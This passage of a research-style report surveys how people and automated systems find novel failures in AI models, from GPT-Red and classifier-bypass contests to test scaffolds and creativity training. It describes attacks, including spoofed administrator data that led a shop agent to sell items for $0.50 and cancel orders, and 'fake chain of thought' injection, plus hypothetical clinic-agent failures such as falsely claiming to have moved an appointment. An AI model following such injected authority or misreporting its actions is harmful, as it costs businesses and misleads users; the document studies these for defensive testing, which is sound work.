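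So this comparison may favour GPT-Red, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* may have favoured people by counting the best result from hundreds of them. GPT-Red clearly did better than the average human attack. The figures don't show whether it did better than the contestants as a group, who may have broken GPT-5.1 in anywhere from 35% to 100% of scenarios.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this with false data that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red was very effective, but its technique was old, as the shop's bot has been falling for the same false authority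 all along.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted every human attack from the contest when the attacks were rerun. This is a large improvement, but people may still be able to break the model, because the contestants wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of test because many of the defences they broke had also done well against fixed collections of old attacks.

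Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people at everything, and that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

### Who discovered the fake chain of thought?

GPT-Red's best-known discovery is the "fake chain of thought". Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The attacker plants text that imitates this reasoning, and the model treats the attacker's instruction as something it has already decided to do. OpenAI calls this a new class of attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the team said they had never seen it before.

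According to Wallace and colleagues, the attack was new when GPT-Red discovered it, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found it independently at around the same time.

Contestants were also using a similar technique, fake chain of thought, in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in the contest attacks, then reduced the labels to 27. Fake chain of thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, and appeared in 13,878 submissions. OpenAI says only that an "early version" of GPT-Red found the technique, so it is unclear whether GPT-Red or the contestants found it first.

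The two discoveries may not be quite the same. The contest label covers any invented reasoning that an attacker puts into the agent's input. GPT-Red's example is more elaborate, and includes a fictitious policy, reasoning about how to follow it, and an instruction that seems to result from that reasoning. GPT-Red's attack is a clever new version of a known technique if "fake reasoning" is already on the list, and a new technique if it isn't.

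In Boden's terms, the discovery looks P-creative. The training rewarded only success, and the attacker came up with fake reasoning fairly late, after simpler tricks had stopped working. GPT-5.5's original training data might have included something similar, which would make this less impressive. The discovery is still good evidence that an automated attacker can surprise the people who built it. But the failure was familiar, because the agent was following instructions from someone it shouldn't trust.

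### Comparisons and contests since then

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a stricter comparison, which measured an automated system against the best human results instead of the average. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system looked for ways past the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. The company compared the system's results with the best entries in bounty programmes between April and September 2026. These programmes pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.

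The system did better than the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other, even though choosing the best entry favours the people, as pooling does. It took between 24 and 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had stayed open for weeks or months.

The 24 comparisons come from eight challenges, each with three generations of classifiers. They aren't independent, because a technique that works against one generation may well work against the next. Anthropic also considered the machine's discoveries more substantial overall than the human ones. That is a judgement of how serious they were, and a familiar technique can expose a serious weakness.

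Gray Swan has since held a new contest for people, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, covered the contest the day it was announced, before there were any results. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told him that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The most successful contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester has to set up the environment and plant the attack where the agent will find it.

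This will make future contests harder to interpret. If people do worse against agents than they did against chatbots, the reason may be that testers like the lawyer from Melbourne did not take part. Their absence could also make the attacks less varied, even if the remaining testers are more skilled.

### A weakness in Go that a machine found first

Sometimes an algorithm finds a weakness and people then learn to use it. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, about a program they had trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was better than any human.

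The attacker won by tricking KataGo rather than by playing Go well. Its best-known trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't seem to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The same trick worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

The algorithm found the weakness. The researchers then studied its winning games, worked out what they had in common, and turned that pattern into a method that a person could follow. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, learned the method and consistently beat top Go programs without help from a computer.

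Nobody had to specify rings as a target for the algorithm, because the rules of Go define failure as losing the game. Any weakness that made KataGo lose would earn a reward, even one nobody had imagined. A search can therefore find a new kind of weakness if all the weaknesses lead to the same outcome and a judge can measure that outcome exactly.

The shop could try something similar by rewarding an attacker for any money missing at the end of the day. This might reveal ways of losing money that nobody had thought of, but it would miss the split refund, because the customer was owed the money and the accounts would balance. Most of what people want from a chatbot or an agent has no clear measure like the final score in Go.

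### Why success doesn't measure novelty

Suppose the shop asks a machine and a person to obtain undeserved refunds in ten scenarios. The machine succeeds in nine, each time by claiming to be a manager. The person succeeds in only two, but in one of them she uses a photographed receipt, which is a new technique. While waiting for a reply in another scenario, she also notices the split refund, which is a new kind of failure. The machine has the higher score, although it found no new techniques or kinds of failure.

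More successes don't solve this problem, because a red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times, as Zorz warned in his report on PIPETTE.

Scoring attacks against a fixed goal can also hide other failures. In the 2025 challenge, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the specified action. If a contestant tried to get one email marked as read and the agent instead deleted the whole inbox, the contestant would earn no points and have good reason to move on.

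People do sometimes notice failures they weren't told to look for. For example, testers of the speech feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. A judge that checked only the words would have missed this. But such cases don't show how often people notice these failures, or whether a good auditing agent would have noticed them too.

### An experiment that would measure it

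A fair test would need a working system, such as a copy of the shop's bot with a realistic payment system, and a detailed list of the failures and techniques the developer already knows. The developer would have to finish the list before the test and not change it after that, because otherwise it would be too easy to decide later that a discovery was obvious.

The organisers would then randomly assign testers to work by hand or with an automated attacker, which would avoid the main problem with Crucible. They would also run the automated attacker alone many times. Every group would get the same budget and the same broad instruction, to find behaviour that the developer would want to know about. The organisers should report the cost of training the attacker separately, because a system like GPT-Red is cheap to run once but very expensive to create, although a human expert's years of experience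 also cost money to acquire.

Next, someone would rewrite every reported failure in the same plain format so that a panel couldn't tell who or what had found it. The panel would try to reproduce each one, decide whether it mattered, and compare it with the developer's list. It would count new wordings, new techniques and new kinds of failure separately.

To avoid comparing hundreds of people with one run, the analysis should compare groups of equal size. If mᵢ of n testers find failure i, the expected number of different failures that a random group of k testers would find is

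D(k) = Σ [1 − C(n − mᵢ, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum runs over all the failures. For example, suppose that five of ten people find a new kind of refund fraud and one finds the split refund. A random group of three has a 92% chance of including someone who found the fraud and a 30% chance of including the person who found the split refund, so D(3) is about 1.22. If all ten runs of the machine find the fraud and none finds the split refund, D(3) for the machine is 1. Three people therefore find slightly more failures on average than three runs of the machine, even though the machine finds the fraud more reliably.

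If three people cost as much as 30 automated runs, the organisers should also compare those two groups, because a company on a fixed budget would have to choose between them.

Finally, the panel should read a random sample of the transcripts with no reported failures. The machine may have caused the split refund a dozen times and marked it as a success each time. Human testers may also have caused it and missed it because they were concentrating on something else. If the machine's transcripts contain many unreported failures, the developer should improve the judge or pay people to read more of them. If they contain hardly any, while the human testers keep finding new ones, the developer should improve how the machine chooses what to try.

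## Which techniques help a tester think of unusual inputs?

A scaffold is a checklist, grid, persona or tool that guides a tester's search for unusual inputs while she works. Just telling her to think of something unusual gives her little guidance, whereas most scaffolds make her change some part of the test she would have written anyway. A scaffold can be useful even if she learns nothing from it and needs it again next week.

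Suppose patients write to a clinic's AI agent, which can search the calendar, book, move and cancel appointments, and send confirmations. Most testers would probably start by asking for an appointment on Tuesday at ten, then ask for a time that is already taken, and then perhaps try to cancel a stranger's appointment. These are good tests, but the clinic has almost certainly run them already.

### Provocations and random words

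In de Bono's lateral thinking, a provocation is a statement that the thinker knows to be false and uses as a stepping stone to new ideas. For the clinic, it might be "patients see the doctor before they book". This can lead the tester to think of a patient who walked in without an appointment and now wants one for the record. The test message is "I saw Dr Lind this morning. Could you book it for me?" The agent might refuse, book a time in the past, or book a visit for tomorrow that the patient doesn't need.

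In random entry, the tester picks a random word and looks for a connection to the system she is testing. "Umbrella" might make her think of things people carry just in case, which could lead her to imagine a patient who writes, "Please book me in for Friday in case I still have a cough." She can send that message, then write again on Thursday that the cough has gone and see whether the agent frees the slot.

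Both techniques start from something other than the tester's usual idea of a booking. Neither helps her judge the result, and many random words won't give her a useful idea.

### Guide words from chemical engineering

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a more systematic way to come up with departures from the normal. Lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, define it as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. According to *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, 2022), British engineers developed it in the mid-1970s for systems that handle very dangerous materials. Engineers have since extended it to software.

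A team takes one part of the design at a time, states what should happen there, and applies a fixed list of guide words. If liquid should flow through a pipe, the team considers no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow, and asks what could cause each and what would happen next. The basic list in *HAZOP*, a set of student notes, also includes "as well as" (something extra happens), "part of" (only some of it happens), "other than" (something else happens instead), and two words for timing, "early" and "late". The clinic example uses only the seven guide words that aren't about timing.

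Normally, a patient asks the clinic for one appointment. Applying "Reverse" produces the case where the clinic asks for a patient, which few testers would think of unprompted.

Mocellin describes HAZOP as a standard activity in process design. Controlled trials comparing how many hazards teams identify with and without guide words are hard to find, so HAZOP's popularity mostly shows that engineers consider it worth the time.

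### A grid for the clinic

A tester using a morphological grid lists the parts of a situation and several values for each, then combines the values to write tests. Quality-diversity search also uses a grid, but to store attacks.

| User | Form of message | State of the system | Guide word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | Short text | Working normally | No |
| Regular patient | Long email | Fully booked | More |
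| Parent booking for a child | Numbered list | Calendar offline | Less |
| Interpreter | Forwarded conversation | Two patients with the same name | As well as |
| Receptionist | Voicemail transcript | | Part of |
| | Photo of a letter | | Reverse |
| | | | Other than |

This gives 5 × 6 × 4 × 7 = 840 combinations. At five minutes each, they would take 70 hours.

A quicker plan is to include every pair of values from different columns in at least one test. This takes at least 42 tests, because each test uses one guide word and one form of message, and there are 7 × 6 = 42 combinations of these. If the tester chooses the user and the system state for each test carefully, 42 tests are enough to cover all 179 pairs in the grid, and they take three and a half hours.

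Running fewer tests can miss a failure that depends on three values together. For example, the agent might fail only when a parent sends a numbered list while the calendar is offline, and the tester may never try that combination. The grid has 638 combinations of three values, and 42 tests can include at most 168 of them.

Here is one test for each guide word:

| Guide word | Other values | Message | Possible failure |
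|---|---|---|---|
| No | Regular patient, short text, two patients with the same name | "It's Anna Berg. I don't need anything, I just wanted to say that my knee is better." | The agent cancels the other Anna Berg's knee appointment. |
| More | Parent, numbered list, fully booked | "1. Leo. 2. Mia. 3. Noah. Check-ups, all at the same time, please." | The agent puts one child on the waiting list and confirms all three. |
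| Less | New patient, voicemail transcript, working normally | "I only need two minutes, so just squeeze me in between two other people." | The agent double-books the doctor. |
| As well as | Interpreter, forwarded conversation, working normally | "She can see the doctor on Thursday at one, and then it's soup at my sister's on Friday." | The agent books the soup. |
| Part of | Regular patient, photo of a letter, calendar offline | An appointment letter with a coffee stain over the date, and a note saying "One week later, please." | The agent guesses the date, or claims to have moved the appointment. |
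| Reverse | Receptionist, long email, fully booked | Three paragraphs about the weather, then "Dr Lind is free on Friday after all. Please find her some patients." | The agent moves people to Friday without asking them. |
| Other than | New patient, short text, working normally | "My tortoise has a cough. Is Tuesday all right?" | The agent registers an 80-year-old patient. |

The receptionist's email could expose a new kind of failure if the clinic's list of failures covers only wrong bookings and leaks of private data. She is entitled to make the request, and the agent does what she asks, but several patients find that their appointments have moved.

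The grid supplied only four values for each test, so the tester still had to invent the soup. Another tester might write a much duller test from the same values.

*AdaT$^2$* (2026) automates a narrower kind of test for customer-service agents, which targets the boundaries in an agent's rules. Its evaluation measures how many explicit boundaries the tests cover and whether they cover both sides. For example, if patients could cancel up to 24 hours ahead, such tests would try cancelling 25 hours ahead and 23 hours ahead. This is useful for explicit limits, but there is no explicit limit on how many patients the agent may move to Friday.

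### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the nearest thing to a controlled trial of such a grid. The rows of their grid, CheckList, are ten language capabilities, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks a simple case with a known answer, such as a request for Tuesday at ten.
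- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. If the patient's name changes from Anna to Ahmed, the agent should offer the same times.
- A directional test changes something that should have a predictable effect. If the patient adds that the problem is urgent, the agent shouldn't offer a later time than before.

Invariance and directional tests compare two responses, so they could catch a contradiction like the one about mobile phones and eyesight.

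In the trial, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that decided whether two questions meant the same thing. Six had no help, six had the list of capabilities, and six had both that list and templates, which fill the gaps in a sentence from a word list. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table shows averages per person.

| | No help | List | List and templates |
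|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list and templates together roughly doubled the number of tests and nearly tripled the number of bugs, but most of the extra bugs came with the list alone. Adding the templates produced 40 times as many examples but less than one extra bug per person, a difference too small to mean much with six people per group. A list of ten headings also costs much less than software.

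The trial counted bugs worth fixing, whether or not they were already known. A participant who found a problem with negation was working from a heading the researchers had supplied, so the failure may have been new only to that participant. Still, the participants with the list together came up with almost all of the researchers' own tests of this type, and some the researchers hadn't thought of.

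A separate session came closer to measuring new kinds of failure. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model that classified text as positive or negative. The team had already tested the model extensively, but it wrote about 30 more tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also proposed capabilities that weren't on the list, such as recognising a complaint that depends on what people expect, as in "There was no air conditioning". There was no control group, however, and the team might have made some of these discoveries without CheckList if it had spent five uninterrupted hours on testing.

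### Letting a model suggest the tests

With CheckList, people invent most of the tests. AdaTest, the tool Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, uses a language model to do more of this. The tester supplies a few examples on a topic, and the language model writes many more like them. AdaTest runs these on the system being tested and shows the tester the ones that failed or came closest to failing. She keeps the sensible ones, which become examples for the next round.

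A tester working on a clinic's scheduling agent might start with "Move my Tuesday appointment to Wednesday", which works. A model then suggests the variation "Move my Tuesday appointment back a day", and the agent moves it to Monday. "Back" can mean earlier or later, and the agent didn't ask which one was meant. The tester keeps that example, and the model's next batch includes "Bring my ten o'clock forward an hour."

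The tool can find failures in small steps. One tester accepted a series of suggestions that began with "This is not good", which a commercial model correctly classified as negative. The series ended with "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated 94% likely to be positive.

Ten experts each did eight tasks of eight minutes, four with AdaTest and four with CheckList. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another trial, 24 people with no technical background tried to find harmless political comments that a moderation model would classify as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler tool. They always used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it could account for a factor of at most 2.5, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

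These trials mostly measured the lowest level of novelty. The researchers chose the topics and counted failures within each, so a participant could score well by finding many wordings of one failure. Their case studies are better evidence of discovery. One team was building a model to spot tasks in emails, and had already used CheckList to look for bugs and the same language model to write examples for fixing them. Two team members then spent an hour with AdaTest and found failures on subjects they hadn't thought of testing, such as sentences like "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". Again, these were new to the team's own list, but there was no control group.

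Both sets of trials are now mainly of historical interest. The models under test were much weaker than today's, and the model that suggested tests was GPT-3. A tester can now ask a far better model for ideas, but the system she is testing may also handle the inputs that caused failures in those trials.

Later tools gave people more control. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) warn that AdaTest's suggestions are likely to lack diversity. They watched six experienced researchers look for failures and turned their strategies into reusable requests that less experienced testers could edit. With the resulting version of AdaTest, practitioners found failures on 26 topics across two tasks. Rastogi and colleagues consider some of these failures under-reported in published work, which is a weaker claim than calling them new.

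They also added a "Not sure" button beside "Pass" and "Fail", which may matter more for finding new kinds of failure. The clinic has no written rule about tortoises, for example, so a tester who has to choose between pass and fail may record a pass and move on. Choosing "Not sure" puts the case in a folder for discussion.

Testers can also widen the suggestions by first mapping concepts related to the subject. Weaver, the tool in *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023), uses a language model to build a knowledge base of these concepts from a starting idea. For the clinic, "appointment" might lead to transport, fasting and school holidays. Practitioners on two real projects found various bugs with Weaver, but the researchers sat with each of them for about three hours and joined the discussion.

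### Personas

Writing as a persona, an imagined user with a different life, can help a tester think of requests they wouldn't make themselves. Suppose the clinic's tester imagines a baker who works nights and gets up at four in the afternoon. The baker writes, "Could I come in first thing, as soon as I'm up?" The agent takes "first thing" to mean early morning and offers him eight o'clock, when he is going to bed.

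In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas to an automated attacker that already varied its prompts by risk and style. The personas included experts with a motive, such as a political strategist, and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers either kept one persona throughout or had a model generate new ones to suit each prompt. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six models. In the table, success is the share of attempts that worked, and diversity is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

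| Persona | Success, GPT-4o (2025) | Diversity | Success, six models (2026) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

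A single expert persona made attacks more successful but also more alike. When the model generated new expert personas instead, the attacks kept most of that extra success without losing variety. Continually generating new ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts but hardly raised the success rate.

The diversity score measures only wording, so it can rise even when a yoga instructor and a strategist use the same technique. Both studies also compared the prompts' embeddings, which reflect meaning as well as wording, but these too can differ when the technique is the same.

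The 2026 study also included sessions with 11 practitioners who test AI systems at work. Each spent about 10 minutes writing attacks by hand, 10 with a tool that offered risk categories and attack styles, and 30 with a tool that rewrote prompts to fit personas they had written themselves. All 11 said their personas had led to prompts they wouldn't have thought of.

The tool also suggested changes, and several participants found these most useful when they didn't follow them. A suggestion about a persona's technical skill prompted one participant to try a persona who lacked technical support and was in a hurry. Deng and colleagues recommend designing such suggestions as "provocations, not prescriptions". These reports are the closest thing to evidence that de Bono's method works for testers of AI systems, but the participants were describing their own thinking, and nobody checked whether their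 ideas were new to anyone else.

The sessions always came in the same order, so practice and tiredness could also have affected the results. Participants who did more editing after the tool had rewritten a prompt had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). These correlations are very uncertain because the study had only 11 participants. The count of successes may also be unreliable, because Deng and colleagues list one participant as having no successes but describe that person's successful jailbreak elsewhere.

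Participants who wrote about themselves were more reluctant to ask for harmful things than those who wrote about somebody else, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. Inventing a character may therefore make a tester more willing to try harmful requests. But another participant noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, so a team that wants to know how interpreters use the clinic's agent should probably ask an interpreter.

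### Instructions with parameters

A team can also vary the instructions it gives testers. In STAR, a method from Google DeepMind, a program gives each tester a different assignment with up to five parameters: the rule to break, how hard to push, what the imaginary user is doing, a topic that the tester chooses, and sometimes a demographic group to target. For the clinic, a tester might be assigned to get the agent to give medical advice while rescheduling a visit, without pressing it, and might choose feet as the topic.

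Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, used this method to collect 8,360 conversations with one model. They found no significant difference between races, or between genders, in how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped content about them. But some combinations of race and gender had an effect that race and gender separately couldn't explain. This is a good argument for testing pairs, because a team that varied one parameter at a time would have missed that effect.

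The researchers also compared STAR with two more open-ended exercises, one from Anthropic and one from DEF CON, a hacker conference. They sorted the conversations by meaning into 20 groups and concluded from a map of the results that STAR's detailed instructions hadn't caused more clustering. But in their counts, STAR's two largest groups, about gender and race, held 42% of its conversations, compared with 37% for Anthropic's two largest and 30% for DEF CON's. STAR's instructions asked for race and gender, so this concentration shows that people followed them. It measures coverage of harms already on a list, not any of the three levels of novelty.

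### Premortems

In a premortem, the leader of a team announces that a project has already failed, and everyone writes down reasons for the failure before sharing any of them. The psychologist Gary Klein described the technique in his 2007 article *Performing a project premortem*. People may mention problems that they had been too polite to bring up. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent member of a military project said that the project's software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

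At the clinic, the leader might announce that it is March and the clinic has switched the agent off. A receptionist writes that the agent filled every gap with routine check-ups, so no appointments were left for patients with sudden problems. Each booking was correct, and every patient who got one was happy. The tester can turn this into a test by simulating a busy week and counting the slots left for urgent cases.

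Klein's article cites research from 1989 as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, the experiment found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and nobody assessed whether those reasons were good.

The review also describes a better test, by Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams, which had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. The plan came from a real project in which people had overlooked some serious risks. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that an expert panel considered both creative and plausible, and were more successful at finding the overlooked ones. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018),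 reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it didn't do better in all of them.

This trial measured something close to the highest level of novelty, because the original planners had overlooked the risks. However, the panel knew what to look for, since those risks had already been discovered.

Other results are mixed. In *Improving Planning* (2017), Peabody compared premortems with imagining the worst case. In one experiment, 72 people gave about as many reasons for failure with either method. In another, 82 people gave more with the premortem. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons in both experiments. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found that the technique made students less confident in a plan for dealing with a security breach, but losing confidence doesn't necessarily help a tester find bugs. None of these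 experiments involved testing an AI system.

### Does a scaffold send everyone to the same places?

Techniques can also narrow the inputs testers try, to some extent. A single expert persona made attacks more alike, and STAR's instructions concentrated conversations on race and gender. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a model that testers had already tested with AdaTest on six concepts, until new failures became hard to find. A different tool, CoDev, then quickly found about five more groups of bugs in each concept.

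But people without guidance also test similar things. In the CheckList trial, those with no help tested an average of 3.2 capabilities, mostly the same few, while those with the list tested 7.5. Testers in Anthropic's open-ended exercise made many requests for help with crime and for explicit stories, although nobody had told them to concentrate on these.

A more serious problem, suggested by STAR's data, is that testers may miss what bothers ordinary users, with or without scaffolds. Weidinger and colleagues found that about 30% of the conversations that real users had flagged for a system's misbehaviour fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with 1.3% of STAR's conversations and about 0.5% of those from each open-ended exercise. Differences in writing style may have affected the grouping, but the gap is very large.

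The clinic could therefore start with complaints from real patients and have testers write down their own ideas before they see any scaffold. It could then give different testers different scaffolds, since Peabody found that the premortem and the worst-case method led people to different kinds of reasons even when the number of reasons was about the same.

The premortem and the grid also lead to different failures at the clinic. All four columns of the grid describe a single conversation, so none of its 840 combinations leads naturally to a week without urgent slots. HAZOP has a similar limit. Mocellin explains that it assumes any problem will show up as a variable departing from its normal value, and each of those check-ups was a normal booking. A tester could have found the problem by applying the guide word "less" to the number of urgent slots left on Monday morning, but only after thinking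 to count them.

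## Can people be taught to find novel failures?

The clinic could give its tester a checklist every Monday, or it could send her on a creativity course and hope that she stops needing checklists. Suppose that after a six-hour course she can list 14 uses for a brick, up from nine. The clinic would also like to know whether she will still be more creative in March, whether this will affect her work, and above all whether she will notice when routine check-ups have filled every urgent slot. There is plenty of evidence on how creativity courses affect scores on tests like the brick one, much less on how they affect work, and only indirect evidence on whether they help people find failures in AI systems.

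### Does training raise scores on creativity tests?

Most studies of creativity training use a test of divergent thinking, such as listing uses for a brick, and score the answers for number, variety or originality. Different tests have different scales, so reviewers often convert each result into a standard measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average of trained group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

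The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary around the average. Suppose untrained people list 10 uses on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If trained people list 12 on average, g is 0.5, ignoring a small correction for small samples. When g is 0.53, about 70% of trained people score higher than the average untrained person, compared with 50% if training has no effect.

Scott, Leritz and Mumford (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training*, combined 70 studies and concluded that well-designed programmes generally work. Later reviews give the average effect of the training as 0.64 or 0.68. But the effect was 1.00 in studies with smaller samples and only 0.35 in those with larger ones. Studies that tested people only after the training averaged 1.01, compared with 0.54 for other designs. More careful experiments therefore tended to find smaller but still positive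 effects.

*The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) reviewed 169 studies with control groups, covering 18,486 participants. The average effect of training was 0.53. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often, reduced it to about 0.3. At 0.3, about 62% of trained people would score higher than the average untrained person.

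Even 0.3 may be too high. Sio and Lortie-Forgues looked for four features of a good experiment: random assignment, a control group given some other training, a test for everyone beforehand, and enough participants to detect an effect of 0.3. No study had all four, and the 19 that had three showed an average effect of 0.28, which fell to between 0.09 and 0.13 after correction. At 0.11, the middle of that range, only about 54% of trained people would score above the untrained average. Nineteen studies are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little reason to expect a large effect.

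The control group's training matters because people who have just taken a six-hour creativity course know that the researchers are hoping for unusual answers, and may try harder without having become more creative. A control group that spends six hours learning something else at least gets the same attention, but only 59 of the 169 studies included one.

These reviews contain little evidence about de Bono's methods in particular. *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, by Haase, Hanel and Gronau, groups his Six Thinking Hats, a method for looking at a problem from one angle at a time, with brainstorming and mind-mapping. The average effect for this group was 0.61, but results varied so much that the predicted effect in a future study ranged from −1.43 to 2.64. A course of this type might therefore make people much less creative or much more. The average isn't a direct test of the hats,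 and it is even weaker evidence about lateral thinking in general.

### Why two reviews disagree about publication bias

Haase and colleagues also found an average effect of 0.53, but no evidence of publication bias. The averages match by coincidence, because the two reviews measured different things. Haase and colleagues combined 158 effects of training, which averaged 0.61, with 174 effects of other ways to increase creativity, such as meditation, music, alcohol and electrical stimulation of the brain, which averaged 0.45.

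Publication bias can make a useless course look effective. Suppose 40 teams test a course that does nothing. In one team's study, the trained group happens to include people who are unusually good at thinking of uses for a brick, and that team publishes its result. The other 39 teams don't publish, so anyone who reads the journals will conclude that the course works. Small studies are especially prone to this bias because their results depend more on luck and only a large effect will be statistically significant. Reviewers therefore check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones.

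Sio and Lortie-Forgues found this pattern clearly in published studies but not in unpublished ones. The published studies also had a higher average effect (0.58 versus 0.38), even though the two sets were similar in size and design. Publication bias is the most likely explanation.

Haase and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. One of their corrections even raised the average slightly. There are several possible reasons for the disagreement:

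- Of their 84 studies, 80 came from peer-reviewed journals, so they could hardly compare published results with unpublished ones.
- They combined very different methods. Drugs had an average effect of 0.10 and meditation 0.66, and differences like this can hide a relationship between a study's size and its result.
- They included only adults and only studies from 2000 onwards, whereas the larger review covered all ages and went back to 1970.

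None of this proves that their sample was biased. But the clinic is paying for a training course, not for meditation or alcohol, so the review by Sio and Lortie-Forgues is more relevant. It also includes 48 unpublished studies.

Their corrected figure is still uncertain. They used four methods, one of which gave two estimates, 0.32 and 0.14. They preferred 0.32, partly because the calculation behind 0.14 tends to underestimate effects when results vary a lot. This was a reasonable choice, since the other three methods gave 0.29 or 0.30, but all four methods rely on assumptions about unseen studies.

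### Does the gain last, and does it reach the workplace?

A higher test score is useful to the clinic only if it leads to better work. About two-thirds of the studies that Sio and Lortie-Forgues reviewed used a divergent-thinking test as their only measure of creativity. They cite an analysis of 70 studies in which scores on such tests had a correlation of 0.17 with creative achievement in real life, so the scores account for about 3% of the variation in achievement. The tester could do well on such a test, for example by listing 40 uses for a brick, and still not think to count the urgent slots.

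*A meta-analysis of creativity training in organizational settings* (McKay, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.86 in studies that tested people immediately after training and 0.40 in studies that tested them later. These were different studies, so the gap doesn't show how much any one group forgot.

The estimated effect on people's behaviour at work was 0.34, slightly larger than the corrected effect on test scores in the bigger review, but it was not statistically significant. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether training has an effect at work, and McKay and colleagues conclude that the field lacks rigorous studies that measure behaviour after a delay.

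Two other reviews found no sign that the gains fade. In Scott and colleagues' review, the average effect was 0.65 in studies with a longer wait before the test and 0.54 in those with a shorter wait. Haase and colleagues found an average effect of 0.74 for training when the test came more than 100 days later. The gains may seem to last because researchers are more likely to follow people for months after a long, intensive course than after an hour of brainstorming, so the courses with late tests may have been better to begin with.

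Researchers have to test the same people more than once to measure directly whether the effects of training fade. Only 23 of the 169 studies in the largest review included a delayed test. Scott and colleagues describe an earlier study in which John Glover retested college students nearly a year after a course. The students still produced more ideas, and more varied and original ones, than untrained students.

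Gains may last without spreading to other tasks. Scott and colleagues also describe an experiment by John Baer, who gave students exercises designed for writing poetry, such as inventing words that suggest other things. The students then wrote more creative poems than a control group, but their stories were no more creative. Similarly, practice with bricks may not help people test a scheduling agent, so a course for testers should probably have them practise on AI systems.

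### Can anyone teach the security mindset?

Teachers of computer security have tried to teach adversarial thinking, or the security mindset, which is closer to the tester's job. It means reasoning about how someone could misuse a system or make it fail. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who helped to popularise the idea, has wondered "how much of this is innate, and how much is teachable". The computer scientist Fred Schneider asked the same question and wrote that the answer was unknown and that few people were looking for it.

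According to *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (Hamman and Hopkinson, 2016), one obstacle is that teachers usually define adversarial thinking as "thinking like a hacker", which is too vague to teach or test. The paper divides the skill into technical knowledge, an unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning. Its example is an intruder from the 1980s who knew a lot about operating systems and covered his tracks carefully. He also realised that a mail program, which delivered messages by moving files into other users' folders, could move a file into the system's own folder. The program's developers had probably never considered this, because nobody had a good reason to send mail to that folder.

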